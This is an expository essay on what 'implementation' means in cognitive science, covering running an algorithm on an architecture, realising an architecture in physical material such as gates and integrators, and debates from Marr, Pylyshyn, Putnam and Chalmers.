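# Three senses of "implementation" in cognitive science: running an algorithm, realising an architecture, and executing a virtual machine

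## Levels of a computing system and what classicism claims

In cognitive science, to implement something usually means to make an abstract description of thinking true of an actual machine or brain. The field needs such a word because many of its theories describe thought the way one might describe software, without mentioning nerve cells, and somebody then has to explain how nerve cells could do the job. But people use the word for several different relations, so a sentence like "the brain implements a language of thought" can mean different things. In the version that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in 1975, a language of thought is a system of sentence-like structures in the head, with parts that work like words, and thinking consists of operations on those structures.

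The claim that the brain implements a classical computing system can mean that the brain runs certain algorithms (step-by-step procedures) on sentence-like representations, using whatever processors and memory it has. It can also mean that nerve cells are arranged so that they make up those processors and that memory, as transistors do in a laptop. Or it can mean that the brain runs a virtual machine as a computer does, by keeping a coded description of a second machine in memory, finding the pieces by address, and carrying them out instruction by instruction.

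Piccinini (2025) separates the first two senses of "implementation" in the main text of *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. He discusses the third in a long footnote, replying to two anonymous readers who had both objected that one computing system in the brain might implement another. Even a simple machine can involve implementation in the first two senses but not the third. A mechanical adding machine runs a procedure for addition, and its toothed wheels make up an adder, but it contains no program.

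### Three levels or four

Most cognitive scientists learned to think about levels from David Marr, an MIT vision researcher whose best-known account of them appeared in 1982, two years after his death. Marr held that understanding any information-processing device requires knowing what it computes and why, what procedure and notation it uses, and what physical form the procedure takes.

Marr illustrated his three levels with a shop's cash register, an example that McClamrock (1991) goes through step by step in *Marr's Three Levels*. The register's function is addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to their sums that stays the same however the numbers are written. Its procedure, or algorithm, might be to use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry whenever a sum exceeds nine. Physically, the digits might be positions on a ten-notch metal wheel or electrical states in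 a digital circuit. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register in a quite different material.

Different algorithms can perform the same computation, and different physical systems can run the same algorithm. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from decision-making. Suppose a person chooses the option with the highest expected value. She could work out every expected value and compare them, use a rule of thumb such as taking the best payoff on the most likely outcome, or imagine a handful of outcomes and average them. Either neurons or silicon could carry out any of these methods.

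Marr's 1982 scheme has a single level below the algorithm, but that level covers both architecture and substrate. The architecture is the organised components and basic operations on which an algorithm runs. In the cash register, it includes parts that hold a digit, add two digits, pass the carry along and make these steps happen in the right order. An engineer can list these parts and the connections between them before choosing a substrate, such as brass or silicon. Piccinini counts architecture as a level in its own right, and his example is multiplication, which fills the last column below.

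| Level | Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* | Marr in 1982 | Multiplying two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | computation | computational theory | the mapping from two numbers to their product |
| Algorithm | algorithms | representation and algorithm | find partial products, then add them |
| Architecture | mechanisms | no separate level | a central processor and memory |
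| Substrate | hardware | hardware implementation | a microchip |

As the second column shows, the four-level version came first. Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio published it in May 1976 and called the third level "mechanisms". A few months later, Marr (1976) described the levels in more detail in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. The bottom level was the working of transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses. The next level up consisted of adders, multipliers, and memories accessed by address or by content, followed by the algorithm and then the theory of the overall computation.

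Marr's example there was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates would use a parallel, optical method. Both methods compute the same function, but the algorithms differ because the available mechanisms differ. Marr added that hardware strongly determines mechanisms. So the 1976 scheme already allowed facts about physical material to bear, through the architecture, on the choice of algorithm.

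Marr left no explanation for dropping the level that anyone in this debate cites, but Poggio gave Piccinini two reasons in private communication. The first was simplicity. The nervous system has only one implementation, and a scientist has to study it anyway to learn the architecture, so a separate level seemed to add little. The second was that three levels matched an earlier scheme that Poggio had worked out with Werner Reichardt in a study of the fly's visual system. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) adds that the levels in the fly study were single cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the animal, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio was directly involved, but these are his recollections from decades later.

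Marr may have merged architecture with hardware rather than forgotten it. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, points out that Marr compared his lowest level to "the detailed computer architecture", and finds a similar double meaning in Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. For Newell, the lowest level was the movement of data between registers in a digital computer, and some organisation of neural circuits in an animal. On either reading of Marr, his 1982 scheme left readers with one word, "implementation", for everything below the algorithm.

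The number of levels need not be four. Poggio thinks any complete list of levels is arbitrary, and his 2012 revision adds learning and evolution at the top but again leaves out mechanisms. McClamrock holds that how many algorithmic levels a given system has is an empirical question. The answer could be none, and in a computer with nested virtual machines it is several. Philosophers known as mechanists regard levels as simplified descriptions of one integrated mechanism, and Piccinini has written along these lines. The distinction between the senses of "implementation" is compatible with all these views, because it requires only that "does this system have an adder?" and "what is the adder made of?" are different questions.

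### What makes a theory classical

Classicism is the view that thinking consists of operations on symbol structures, and that these operations are sensitive to how the structures are built. The name comes from its models, which descend from the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and the von Neumann machine, the ordinary computer with a processor and a stored program. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, gives the usual definition, which has two conditions.

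The first concerns representations. Some must be simple, like a single word, and others complex. A complex representation must have parts that are themselves representations, and its meaning must depend on the meanings of those parts and how they fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this a combinatorial syntax and semantics.

The second condition, on processes, is that an operation must apply to a representation because of the representation's form. Their example is a rule of inference that takes anything of the form "P and Q" and yields P. The rule turns "A and B" into "A", and "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)". Whatever the letters stand for, the operation only has to find the main "and" and keep what comes before it.

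Fodor and Pylyshyn want both conditions taken literally, as claims about brains. If one symbol is part of another, some physical relation between brain states has to correspond to that "part of". They make this precise with a mapping, F, from expressions to physical states. First assign a state F(A) to each simple symbol. Then choose one physical relation, call it R, and require for any expressions P and Q that

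F(P and Q) = R(F(P), F(Q)).

Applying the rule twice gives the state for "(A and B) and C". The inner expression gets R(F(A), F(B)), and the whole gets R(R(F(A), F(B)), F(C)). The same relation joins the parts at every depth, so a process that responds to R can treat short and long conjunctions alike. The second condition requires the process to respond to R. If a system contains structured expressions but its behaviour does not depend on their structure, it fails this condition, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would not call it classical.

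They illustrate the difference with two toy machines that both infer "A" from "A and B". The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The second is a network in which activating the node labelled "A and B" excites the node labelled "A". The expression "A and B" on the tape contains an "A", as a written sentence contains its words. The node for "A and B" is connected to the node for "A" but does not contain it.

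The labels on the network can mislead, because the label "A and B" contains an "A", but they are notes for the human reader and have no effect on what the network does. Swapping them would not change how activation spreads, whereas changing the symbols on the tape would change what the first machine does. Spreading each node over many units, as network modellers often do, is not enough to give the representation meaningful parts. A pattern across a hundred units has parts, but unless those parts are themselves meaningful, the pattern is as simple a representation as a single node.

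According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a classical system may carry out many operations at once, and it needs neither a central controller nor explicit statements of the rules it follows. Classicism therefore does not require the mind to work serially, so critics are mistaken when they attack it for assuming this.

Piccinini adds that the symbols must be digital, a requirement he thinks classicists nearly always assume without stating. A digit, in his sense, is a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types, which the system can reliably tell apart, and digits can form strings with a clear order. Letters on a page are digits in this sense, but a voltage that may take any value in a range is not. He calls the combination of classicism, the hypothesis of mental sentences and digital encoding the Classical language of thought, and distinguishes three versions by how much machinery they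 require. The weak version requires only that digital computing systems of some kind carry out cognition. The moderate version requires special-purpose digital processors and a separate digital memory. The strong version requires processors controlled by stored programs, as in an ordinary computer.

A classicist might reject the added requirement that computation be digital. Neither of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions mentions digits, and one could try to meet both with states that vary continuously. Piccinini would call such a system Nonclassical, so the disagreement would be partly about terminology. It would not be entirely so, since Fodor himself thought of computation as digital, and told Piccinini in 2005 that what people called computational neurology was not really computation.

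There is a similar mismatch over the word "architecture". Fodor and Pylyshyn use it to mean the basic operations and resources that work on representations, the sort of thing a user's manual describes. Piccinini points out that this belongs at the algorithmic level, and he uses "architecture" to mean the set of components that do the processing. So when Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude in their 1988 paper that the mind has a classical architecture, their claim is about symbols and the operations on them, and it does not follow that anyone has looked for the components.

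### Connectionism and the disputed word

Connectionism models cognition with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it, weighted by the strength of each connection, and changes its state according to the total. A network learns by adjusting its weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, connectionism became a serious rival to classicism in the 1980s, and the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues, served as its manifesto. Networks appealed to people partly because units and connections somewhat resemble neurons and synapses. Piccinini reserves the term "connectionism" for network models that are not constrained by evidence about real brains, and calls work that is constrained by it computational neuroscience.

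"Implementation" became the disputed word because neural networks and digital computers can each implement the other. Researchers run neural networks as programs on digital computers, and digital computers are themselves networks of logic gates, tiny circuits that compute functions such as "and" and "or". The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that one can build an arbitrary computing machine out of simple threshold units, except that real brains are finite. Finding a network in the head would therefore not settle whether thinking is classical. Connectionists divided over what their networks were for. Eliminative connectionists, a term that goes back to Steven Pinker and Alan Prince in 1988, want networks to replace classical models. Implementationist connectionists keep the classical model as the higher-level description and use networks to explain how the brain carries it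 out.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's implementation argument is that connectionism could explain how a classical mind is implemented but is not itself a theory of cognition. They could readily grant connectionists the first role because they counted a level as cognitive only if its states represent something. A network of neurons that represent nothing on their own could therefore lie beneath a classical mind just as well as beneath a connectionist one. The language of thought still has defenders, among them Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, and the implementing role is still open to connectionists. To accept it, a connectionist would have to agree that what happens among the units is no part of the theory of thinking.

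## First sense: running an algorithm on an architecture

In the first sense of "implementation", which is the one classicists have in mind, an architecture runs an algorithm. People who multiply on paper can describe their method step by step without knowing what their neurons are doing. Classicists want a theory of thinking to describe methods like this, so they leave the activity of neural units to another theory.

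An algorithm runs on an architecture only if each of its steps is a primitive operation of that architecture or a combination of such operations. A primitive operation is one the architecture performs directly, without carrying out a further algorithm at the same level. In an ordinary processor, adding two numbers is primitive. The adder has inner workings, but a program cannot stop it halfway or rearrange what it does.

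### Multiplying 13 by 12

We can imagine two simple machines. The adding machine's only arithmetic primitive adds two numbers. The shifting machine can also move the digits of a number one place to the left and put a zero in the gap, so that 13 becomes 130. We count each addition or shift as one step, however large the numbers, and ignore the work of keeping track.

One way to multiply 13 by 12 is repeated addition, which starts with 13 and adds 13 eleven times, giving 26, 39 and so on up to 156. This takes 11 steps on either machine because it doesn't use shifts.

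The other way is to find partial products and add them. The shifting machine shifts 13 to get 130, adds 13 and 13 to get 26, and adds 130 and 26 to get 156, taking 3 steps. The adding machine cannot shift, so it gets to 130 by starting with 13 and adding 13 nine times. With one more addition for 26 and another for the total, it needs 11 steps. Partial products save the adding machine no steps on this problem, though they do with a larger multiplier.

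| Problem | Method | Steps on the adding machine | Steps on the shifting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 12 | repeated addition | 11 | 11 |
| 13 × 12 | partial products | 11 | 3 |
| 13 × 45 | repeated addition | 44 | 44 |
| 13 × 45 | partial products | 17 | 9 |

If the multiplier has tens digit t and units digit u, neither of them zero, repeated addition takes 10t + u − 1 steps on both machines. Partial products take t + u steps on the shifting machine and t + u + 8 on the adding machine. Both methods compute the same function, so you could never tell from a list of questions and answers which one a machine was using. The number of steps depends on the architecture as well as the algorithm.

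Four years before his paper with Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) gave a stricter account of this relation in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*. He uses "functional architecture" for the basic resources that a system offers for making programs. An algorithm runs directly on an architecture only if, for every elementary step, the architecture has a primitive operation with the same input-output behaviour. If the machine needs several operations to imitate a step, Pylyshyn says that it is emulating a second architecture, and that the algorithm runs directly on the emulated one. By this standard, the adding machine uses its nine additions to emulate a shifting machine, and partial products runs directly on the shifting machine rather than on the adding machine.

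Emulating an algorithm on a different architecture can change how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Pylyshyn's example is a hash table, which stores entries so that a short calculation on a name gives the address of the matching entry. On a machine that can go straight to any address, the number of steps needed to find an entry hardly depends on how many entries there are. A Turing machine emulating the same procedure has to move along its tape, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of strings on the tape, so doubling the table roughly quadruples the number of steps. The emulation still gives the right answers, but it loses the nearly constant number of steps that made the algorithm worth using.

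### When two systems use the same algorithm

Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute them by the same algorithm, down to the primitive operations. A calculator and a careful schoolchild are weakly equivalent at multiplication. To explain how the child multiplies, a psychologist needs a model that is strongly equivalent to the child.

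This raises the question of when two procedures count as the same, and computer science had no well-developed theory of that for Pylyshyn to borrow. He proposed a partial test, which he called complexity equivalence. Two programs are complexity-equivalent if their use of computational resources varies with the input in the same way, when any unbroken series of operations that always has the same length is counted as a single step.

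This test gives the right results for the multiplication example. The adding machine always uses exactly nine additions to imitate a shift, so the nine can be collapsed into one step. Partial products on the adding machine is therefore equivalent to partial products on the shifting machine, even though 13 × 12 takes 11 steps on the first and 3 on the second. Repeated addition contains a loop whose number of passes depends on the multiplier, so it can't be collapsed in this way. It is therefore not equivalent to partial products, even though both methods happen to take 11 steps for 13 × 12 on the adding machine.

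Pylyshyn regarded complexity equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. It is also stricter in one respect than the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". Two programs that search a list from opposite ends fail the test, because one finds an item near the front in few steps and the other in many, yet many computer scientists would say that they use the same algorithm.

### What response times can show

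Complexity equivalence is useful to psychologists because they can apply it without knowing the architecture in advance. Suppose someone computes 13 × 19 and then 13 × 21. Repeated addition takes 18 steps for the first problem and 20 for the second, so the second should be slightly slower. The partial products method takes 10 steps and then 3 on the shifting machine, or 18 and then 11 on the adding machine, so the second should be faster on both. If the person is much quicker at 13 × 21, that is evidence against repeated addition on either architecture.

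Inferring algorithms from response times requires assuming that a larger number of primitive steps takes more time. Pylyshyn accepted that this could be false in any given case. A computer may be slow on one occasion because its disk arm had far to travel, which has nothing to do with the algorithm. He trusted response times, used with care, because results based on them often agree with results from other methods. He also insisted that a model must do more than predict the times. A program that printed a plausible response time with its answer would match the data but not explain them, because the printed time would be unrelated to how the program reached its answer.

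A further difficulty is that people can imitate machines. A patient person could act out the adding machine's procedure, and the experimenter would be timing the imitation. Pylyshyn replied that many regularities in response times involve operations lasting only 20 to 100 milliseconds, and that psychologists assume such fast operations belong to the basic architecture. That assumption is less safe for slower operations. In one common task, people decide whether a string of letters is a word, and they take much longer than they need to read one. They may be double-checking, in which case the task measures a compound process.

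A compound process can still be informative when one part of it repeats. Saul Sternberg's 1966 memory-scanning experiment is the standard case. People memorised a short list of digits and then judged whether a new digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about the same amount to the response time. The whole judgement is clearly not primitive, but the usual interpretation is that the added time comes from one more primitive comparison.

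Besides measuring response times, researchers can find out that an operation has parts by asking people to solve a problem aloud and report the intermediate steps, although people leave some out and invent others. They can also study errors. Researchers could explain children's seemingly random mistakes in subtraction only by supposing many small sub-procedures, any of which a child might have wrong. Pylyshyn took evidence of this kind to show that an operation is not primitive. Its absence is much weaker evidence that an operation is primitive, since a better experiment may yet find the parts.

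Some critics doubt that behaviour can support strong equivalence. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that one can always adjust a model's processes to make up for a change in its representations, so that two quite different models predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn answered that scientists in every field face rival theories that fit the same finite set of observations, and that they choose the one that explains most without constant adjustment. This is a fair reply to the general worry, but *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a more specific one. It argues that processing times, verbal reports and similar evidence cannot decide between computational models unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state.

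Pylyshyn held that every occasion on which someone thinks that 2 + 3 = 5 is some event in a brain, but that these events need not share any physical property, and so need not last equally long. He did think it plausible, as an empirical matter, that an elementary operation takes roughly the same time whenever it occurs. Response-time evidence relies on something close to this, so even identifying algorithms from behaviour requires assuming a regularity in the brain.

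### Operations that beliefs cannot change

Pylyshyn's second test is whether an operation is cognitively penetrable, meaning that it changes in a way that makes rational sense given the content of a person's beliefs and goals. If people imagine an object moving off slowly because they believe it is heavy, the imagined movement is cognitively penetrable. Pylyshyn concludes that an explanation of the movement has to mention beliefs and inferences, so the movement cannot be a primitive operation of the architecture.

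Pylyshyn's test follows from the role he gives the architecture. Psychologists explain a change in behaviour by a change in beliefs and goals, together with a fixed set of operations that work on them. If the operations themselves changed to suit the beliefs, they would need the same kind of explanation as the behaviour, and it would be pointless to call them basic. Pylyshyn does allow the architecture to change through illness, growth or mood. He also allows that long practice may turn a slow sequence of steps into a new primitive, much as a programmer can speed up a routine by compiling it.

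Critics offered counterexamples. Believing that a threat is near makes the heart beat faster, and people can learn some control over their heart rate, yet nobody thinks the heart works by inference. The philosopher Georges Rey pointed out that people's beliefs can affect almost anything through their actions, including the reproductive cycle of chickens. Pylyshyn replied that these influences are of the wrong sort. The belief causes the faster heartbeat, but the heartbeat does not follow from the content of the belief as a conclusion follows from premises.

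Pylyshyn admitted that telling the two kinds of influence apart takes judgement, but said that psychologists make the same judgement whenever they assume that subjects acted on the meaning of their instructions rather than, say, their loudness. The reply works for clear cases, and he intended the test mainly for those. In practice, however, an experimenter sees the behaviour of a whole person, so a belief that changes the result may have acted on a component other than the one under study.

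### The dispute over mental rotation

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid objects and asked whether the two had the same shape. The time people took increased linearly with the angle between the objects. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people turn one object in imagination until it lines up with the other. Some psychologists went further and took the result to show that rotation is a primitive, an operation built into the brain that turns an image as a whole through all the positions in between.

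Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, derived a prediction from this view. If rotation is primitive, its rate should not depend on what the person intends to do with the image afterwards. A harder comparison may take longer, but it should add the same delay at every angle.

In the first of two experiments, 13 people imagined turning a simple line figure until it matched the orientation of a second figure, and then judged whether the second was part of the first. The angles ran from 0 to 105 degrees. Across the two experiments, the apparent rate of rotation changed with practice, with the figure and with the comparison, and it was higher when the second figure was a "good" part of the first. Pylyshyn concluded that people go through the figure piece by piece, and that response time rises linearly with angle because of the number of steps this takes.

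Pylyshyn also argued, in his work on tacit knowledge, that his second test counts against treating rotation as a primitive. People in imagery experiments may understand the task as imagining what they would see if a real object turned. They know a larger turn takes longer, so they allow more time for it, and changing the instructions can change the result.

Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011), in *Mental Rotation Is Not Easily Cognitively Penetrable*, tested this with 72 volunteers in three groups. They told the first group to rotate the objects mentally, the second to imagine each object jumping to its new position, and the third to compare the objects segment by segment. They also told the second and third groups not to rotate the objects. If people were only acting out their beliefs about turning objects, these two groups should have had no reason to take longer over larger angles.

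All three groups did take longer. With objects like Shepard and Metzler's, set at 0, 50, 100 or 150 degrees to each other, a straight line accounted for between 94.8% and 96.1% of the variation due to orientation in each group. With tilted letters and digits it accounted for about 90%. In a second experiment, people first watched new objects turn at different speeds, but this made no difference to how fast they rotated the objects in imagination. This is perhaps the better test of tacit knowledge, because it varies what people have learned about the objects rather than the strategy they try to follow. In the first experiment, the "leap" group may have been unable to follow their strategy, although they said afterwards that they had.

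These results are good evidence that beliefs do not easily change mental rotation, but they do not show that rotation is primitive. Pylyshyn found in 1979 that the rate of rotation depends on the figure and the comparison, which suggests that rotation has parts, and an operation can have parts that no belief affects. Borst and colleagues note that Pylyshyn never attributed every rotation effect to tacit knowledge. A process that turns a figure one piece at a time, by some smaller primitive operation, would fit both sets of results. Pylyshyn warned in 1984 that his two tests might not classify the same operations as primitive, and for rotation they seem to give different results.

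### Where the architecture begins

The tests look for primitive operations, but a list of operations may not amount to an architecture. Piccinini makes this objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 user's-manual account, and he says his own notion of architecture is closer to Pylyshyn's earlier "functional architecture".

The earlier notion is closer than this suggests. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, quotes Pylyshyn's 1984 comparison of a functional architecture to "a manual that defines some programming language". Pylyshyn also allowed the basic resources to be hardware or software. A manual might list "multiply" because the machine has a multiplying circuit, or because someone has written a routine that adds repeatedly, and the programmer need not know which. For Pylyshyn, both machines offer multiplication as a basic resource, but for Piccinini they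 have different architectures, because he wants to know what processors and memory each one has.

The psychologist Michael Dawson offers a way to reconcile the two in LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*. One explains an algorithm by the primitives that make it up, and the primitives by how a physical device carries them out, so an architecture needs both kinds of description. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it from the algorithm's side, and Piccinini from the machinery's. The dispute is therefore partly verbal, but the two descriptions are not interchangeable. Breaking a mental capacity into simpler operations has to stop at operations that physical causes can explain, or each explanation will need another of the same kind. Classicists who call an operation primitive are therefore committed to something in the brain performing it, even if their description of the architecture leaves that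 out.

### What a classicist can set aside

The first sense supports one of the classicist's main claims. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the psychological hypothesis includes only the algorithm and its representations, not the details of how a particular program or machine carries it out. If the hypothesis is that children multiply by partial products, the programming language of the psychologist's simulation and the speed of the computer do not matter. Nor is it an objection to the hypothesis that the simulation has no neurons, or that it takes a microsecond where a child takes ten seconds.

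The more a classicist's theory specifies, the less the classicist can set aside. Whether a child reaches 130 by shifting in one step or by adding up to it doesn't matter to the claim that children use partial products, but it does matter to a strongly equivalent model, because the two methods rely on different primitive operations. Pylyshyn wanted psychology to aim at strong equivalence, so by his standard the choice of architecture is part of the theory.

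All of this assumes that the system's architecture can run the algorithm. Suppose the adding machine can store only the two numbers it was given, a count of the additions and one running total. It can multiply 13 by 12 by repeated addition, but it cannot find the partial products separately and then add them, because it has nowhere to keep 130 while it works out 26. The claim that it uses partial products would be false because of the machine's memory, and saying that implementation is irrelevant to the choice of algorithm would not defend it.

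The same holds for a classical theory of thought, which needs an architecture that can store structured symbols and operate on their structure. Behavioural tests like Pylyshyn's can make one hypothesis about the algorithm more likely than another, and so indirectly support the architecture it requires. But they are better at ruling out proposed primitives than at confirming them, and Piccinini argues that many different architectures could produce the same behaviour. Finding out which one a brain has also requires asking what architectures neurons can realise, a question about the second sense of implementation.

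## Second sense: realising an architecture in physical material

In the second sense of "implementation", physical material makes up an architecture. An engineer has arranged relays or silicon, or evolution has arranged neurons, so that the parts and their effects on one another amount to a processor, a memory or whatever else the architecture includes. Saying that the material "realises" the architecture is less confusing, because programmers use "implementation" for many other things.

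Wiggershaus points out in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation* that, in computing, "implementation" mostly refers to a relation between descriptions. A compiler, for example, translates a program into machine code, which is another string of symbols. But the machine code must ultimately correspond to something physical, and that is a different kind of relation, because a voltage is not a string of symbols.

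### One gate in two materials

A logic gate is about the smallest component that shows how realisation works. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

One can build an AND gate from two relays. A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Current through its coil pulls a metal arm against a contact and closes another circuit. If the two relays' contacts are wired one after the other between a battery and the output wire, current reaches the output only when both contacts are closed, and so only when both coils carry current. If current counts as 1 and no current as 0, the pair computes AND.

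The usual transistor version of an AND gate uses six transistors as switches with no moving parts. An n-type transistor conducts when the voltage on its control terminal is high, and a p-type conducts when it is low. Four of the six compute the opposite of AND. Two n-types are connected in series between the output and ground, and two p-types are connected in parallel between the output and the power supply. When both inputs are high, the n-types connect the output to ground, so it goes low. When either input is low, the path to ground is broken and at least one p-type connects the output to the supply, so it goes high. The last two transistors invert this result.

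A relay gate takes thousandths of a second to switch, and a transistor gate takes less than a millionth. An engineer could still build the same adder from either kind of gate by following the same diagram.

Voltage varies continuously, so the designer has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. In one common family of 5-volt chips, a gate treats any input below 1.5 volts as 0 and any input above 3.5 volts as 1. Its output, once it settles, is within 0.05 volts of either 0 or 5. Suppose a gate puts out 4.95 volts and interference on the wire lowers it by 1 volt. The next gate receives 3.95 volts, still treats it as a 1, and puts out a signal that is again within 0.05 volts of 0 or 5. Because each gate removes the error, a signal can go through millions of gates without a 1 gradually becoming a 0.

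Voltages between 1.5 and 3.5 volts do not count as either digit. An input in that range can leave both types of transistor partly conducting, and the manufacturer guarantees nothing about the output. But a signal has to cross the range every time it changes, so a clock makes the memory elements take in a value only after the gates have had time to settle. A memory element that takes in a voltage in mid-change can stay between its two states for an unpredictable time before it reaches one of them. Engineers can make this rare but cannot rule it out. The correspondence between voltages and digits therefore holds only for certain ranges at certain moments, and maintaining it takes resources. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Case Against Medium Independence*, gives the example of the fans that keep a computer from overheating, whose only contribution to the computation is to stop heat from interfering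 with it.

The designer also chooses which range stands for 1. *From Maps to Metabolism* makes much of this choice.

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 volts is 1 | If 0 volts is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
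| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The same device computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) concludes that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping. But even if we label each of the three wires separately, this gate can compute only eight of the sixteen possible two-input functions. "Exclusive or", which is 1 when the inputs differ, is not among them. The voltages in the first three columns are the same for every observer, and they rule out the other eight functions.

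### An integrator in two materials

A physical system can realise an architecture without using digits. Engineers once solved differential equations on analog computers, which work on continuously varying quantities. A basic component of these machines is the integrator, which keeps a running total of a changing quantity.

The mechanical integrator has a flat disc that turns steadily, a ball that rests on the disc, and a roller that the ball turns. The input is the ball's distance from the centre of the disc. The greater this distance, the faster the disc's surface moves beneath the ball and the faster the roller turns. Suppose the disc turns at one radian per second, and the ball spends three seconds 2 centimetres from the centre and then four seconds 1 centimetre from it. The disc's surface moves 6 centimetres beneath the ball in the first period and 4 in the second, so the roller's surface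 moves 10 centimetres, which is the integral of the ball's distance from the centre over time.

An electronic integrator uses an operational amplifier, which has a very high gain. A resistor connects the incoming voltage to the amplifier's input, and a capacitor connects the output back to that input. The output adjusts until the input point is almost exactly 0 volts. The current through the resistor is then proportional to the incoming voltage, and all of it flows into the capacitor, where it accumulates as charge. With a one-megohm resistor and a one-microfarad capacitor, applying 2 volts for three seconds and then 1 volt for four seconds gives an output of −10 volts, which is the integral with its sign reversed.

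Neither integrator has anything like the gate's voltage bands, so if the ball slips a little or some charge leaks away, the error stays in the total. The mechanical integrator can integrate one variable with respect to any other, because another part of the machine can drive its disc, while the electronic one, without extra parts, integrates only with respect to time. An engineer who changes the material of an analog computer may therefore have to change its architecture too.

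### What realisation requires

An architecture is an abstract description, and philosophers have long argued about when a physical system fits one. Hilary Putnam's simple answer in the 1960s was that the system's physical states must map to computational states, and its physical changes must mirror the computational ones. In the transistor gate, voltages above 3.5 map to 1 and voltages below 1.5 map to 0, and whenever both inputs map to 1, the output soon does too.

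This condition is too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms through four temperatures in the morning sun. If we map the first and third temperatures to 0 and the other two to 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just like a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input.

The obvious reply is that the mapping must also hold counterfactually. If someone had brought the rock to the first temperature in the evening, it would not have gone on to the second. The gate would have given the right output for any of the four pairs of inputs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) similarly argues that a system that once goes through states matching 3 × 3 = 9 does not multiply unless other inputs would also have led to the right products. Many philosophers add that each state has to cause the next.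 The rock fails this condition too, because the sun causes its change in temperature.

David Chalmers also requires the physical system to have a separate part corresponding to each separate component in the description. An AND gate, for example, needs two physical inputs that can each be in either state regardless of the other's state. This requirement matters more for realising an architecture than for matching a bare sequence of states, because an architecture consists of components and their organisation.

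### Does a wall compute everything?

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the computational view of mind he had helped to found. He argued that simple mappings are so loose that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state follows which.

Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, C and then A again. A wall's molecules are never arranged in quite the same way twice, so we can label its conditions in four successive minutes w1, w2, w3 and w4. If we define A as "w1 or w4", B as w2 and C as w3, the wall has also gone through A, B, C, A. The same method works for any automaton and any number of steps. John Searle argued in a similar spirit that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements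 of its molecules had the right form.

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam's conclusion is weaker but still awkward for psychology. Any system with the right input-output behaviour would realise every automaton with that behaviour. If we describe repeated addition and partial products as automata, then anything that multiplies correctly would be using both methods, and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence would be no stricter than weak equivalence. This would not help classicism, because although the brain would realise a classical architecture, so would the wall, and the brain would also realise every connectionist architecture.

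Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better theory of implementation. Putnam's construction matches the states a rock passes through to a single run of an automaton, such as A, B, C, A, but it doesn't settle what the rock would have done if it had started in C. Chalmers conceded that a cleverer construction avoids this problem. It uses a rock that contains a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting stands for a different starting state, and we can match the clock's successive readings under that setting to the run the automaton would make from that state. These matches hold counterfactually, because the clock would have kept ticking whatever the setting.

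His remedy was to use automata whose states are lists of values, like the contents of a row of memory cells. Each item on the list has to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Even ten two-valued cells have 1,024 possible combinations. From each combination, the ten parts would have to move to the one the rules prescribe, and nobody has reason to think that ten patches of a wall would do so.

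In reply, Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a finite period, every open system passes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing a program. This may trouble someone who thinks that a single run of the right program is enough to produce a mind. It does not affect realisation, because calling something an adder is a claim about what it would do with numbers other than the ones it was given.

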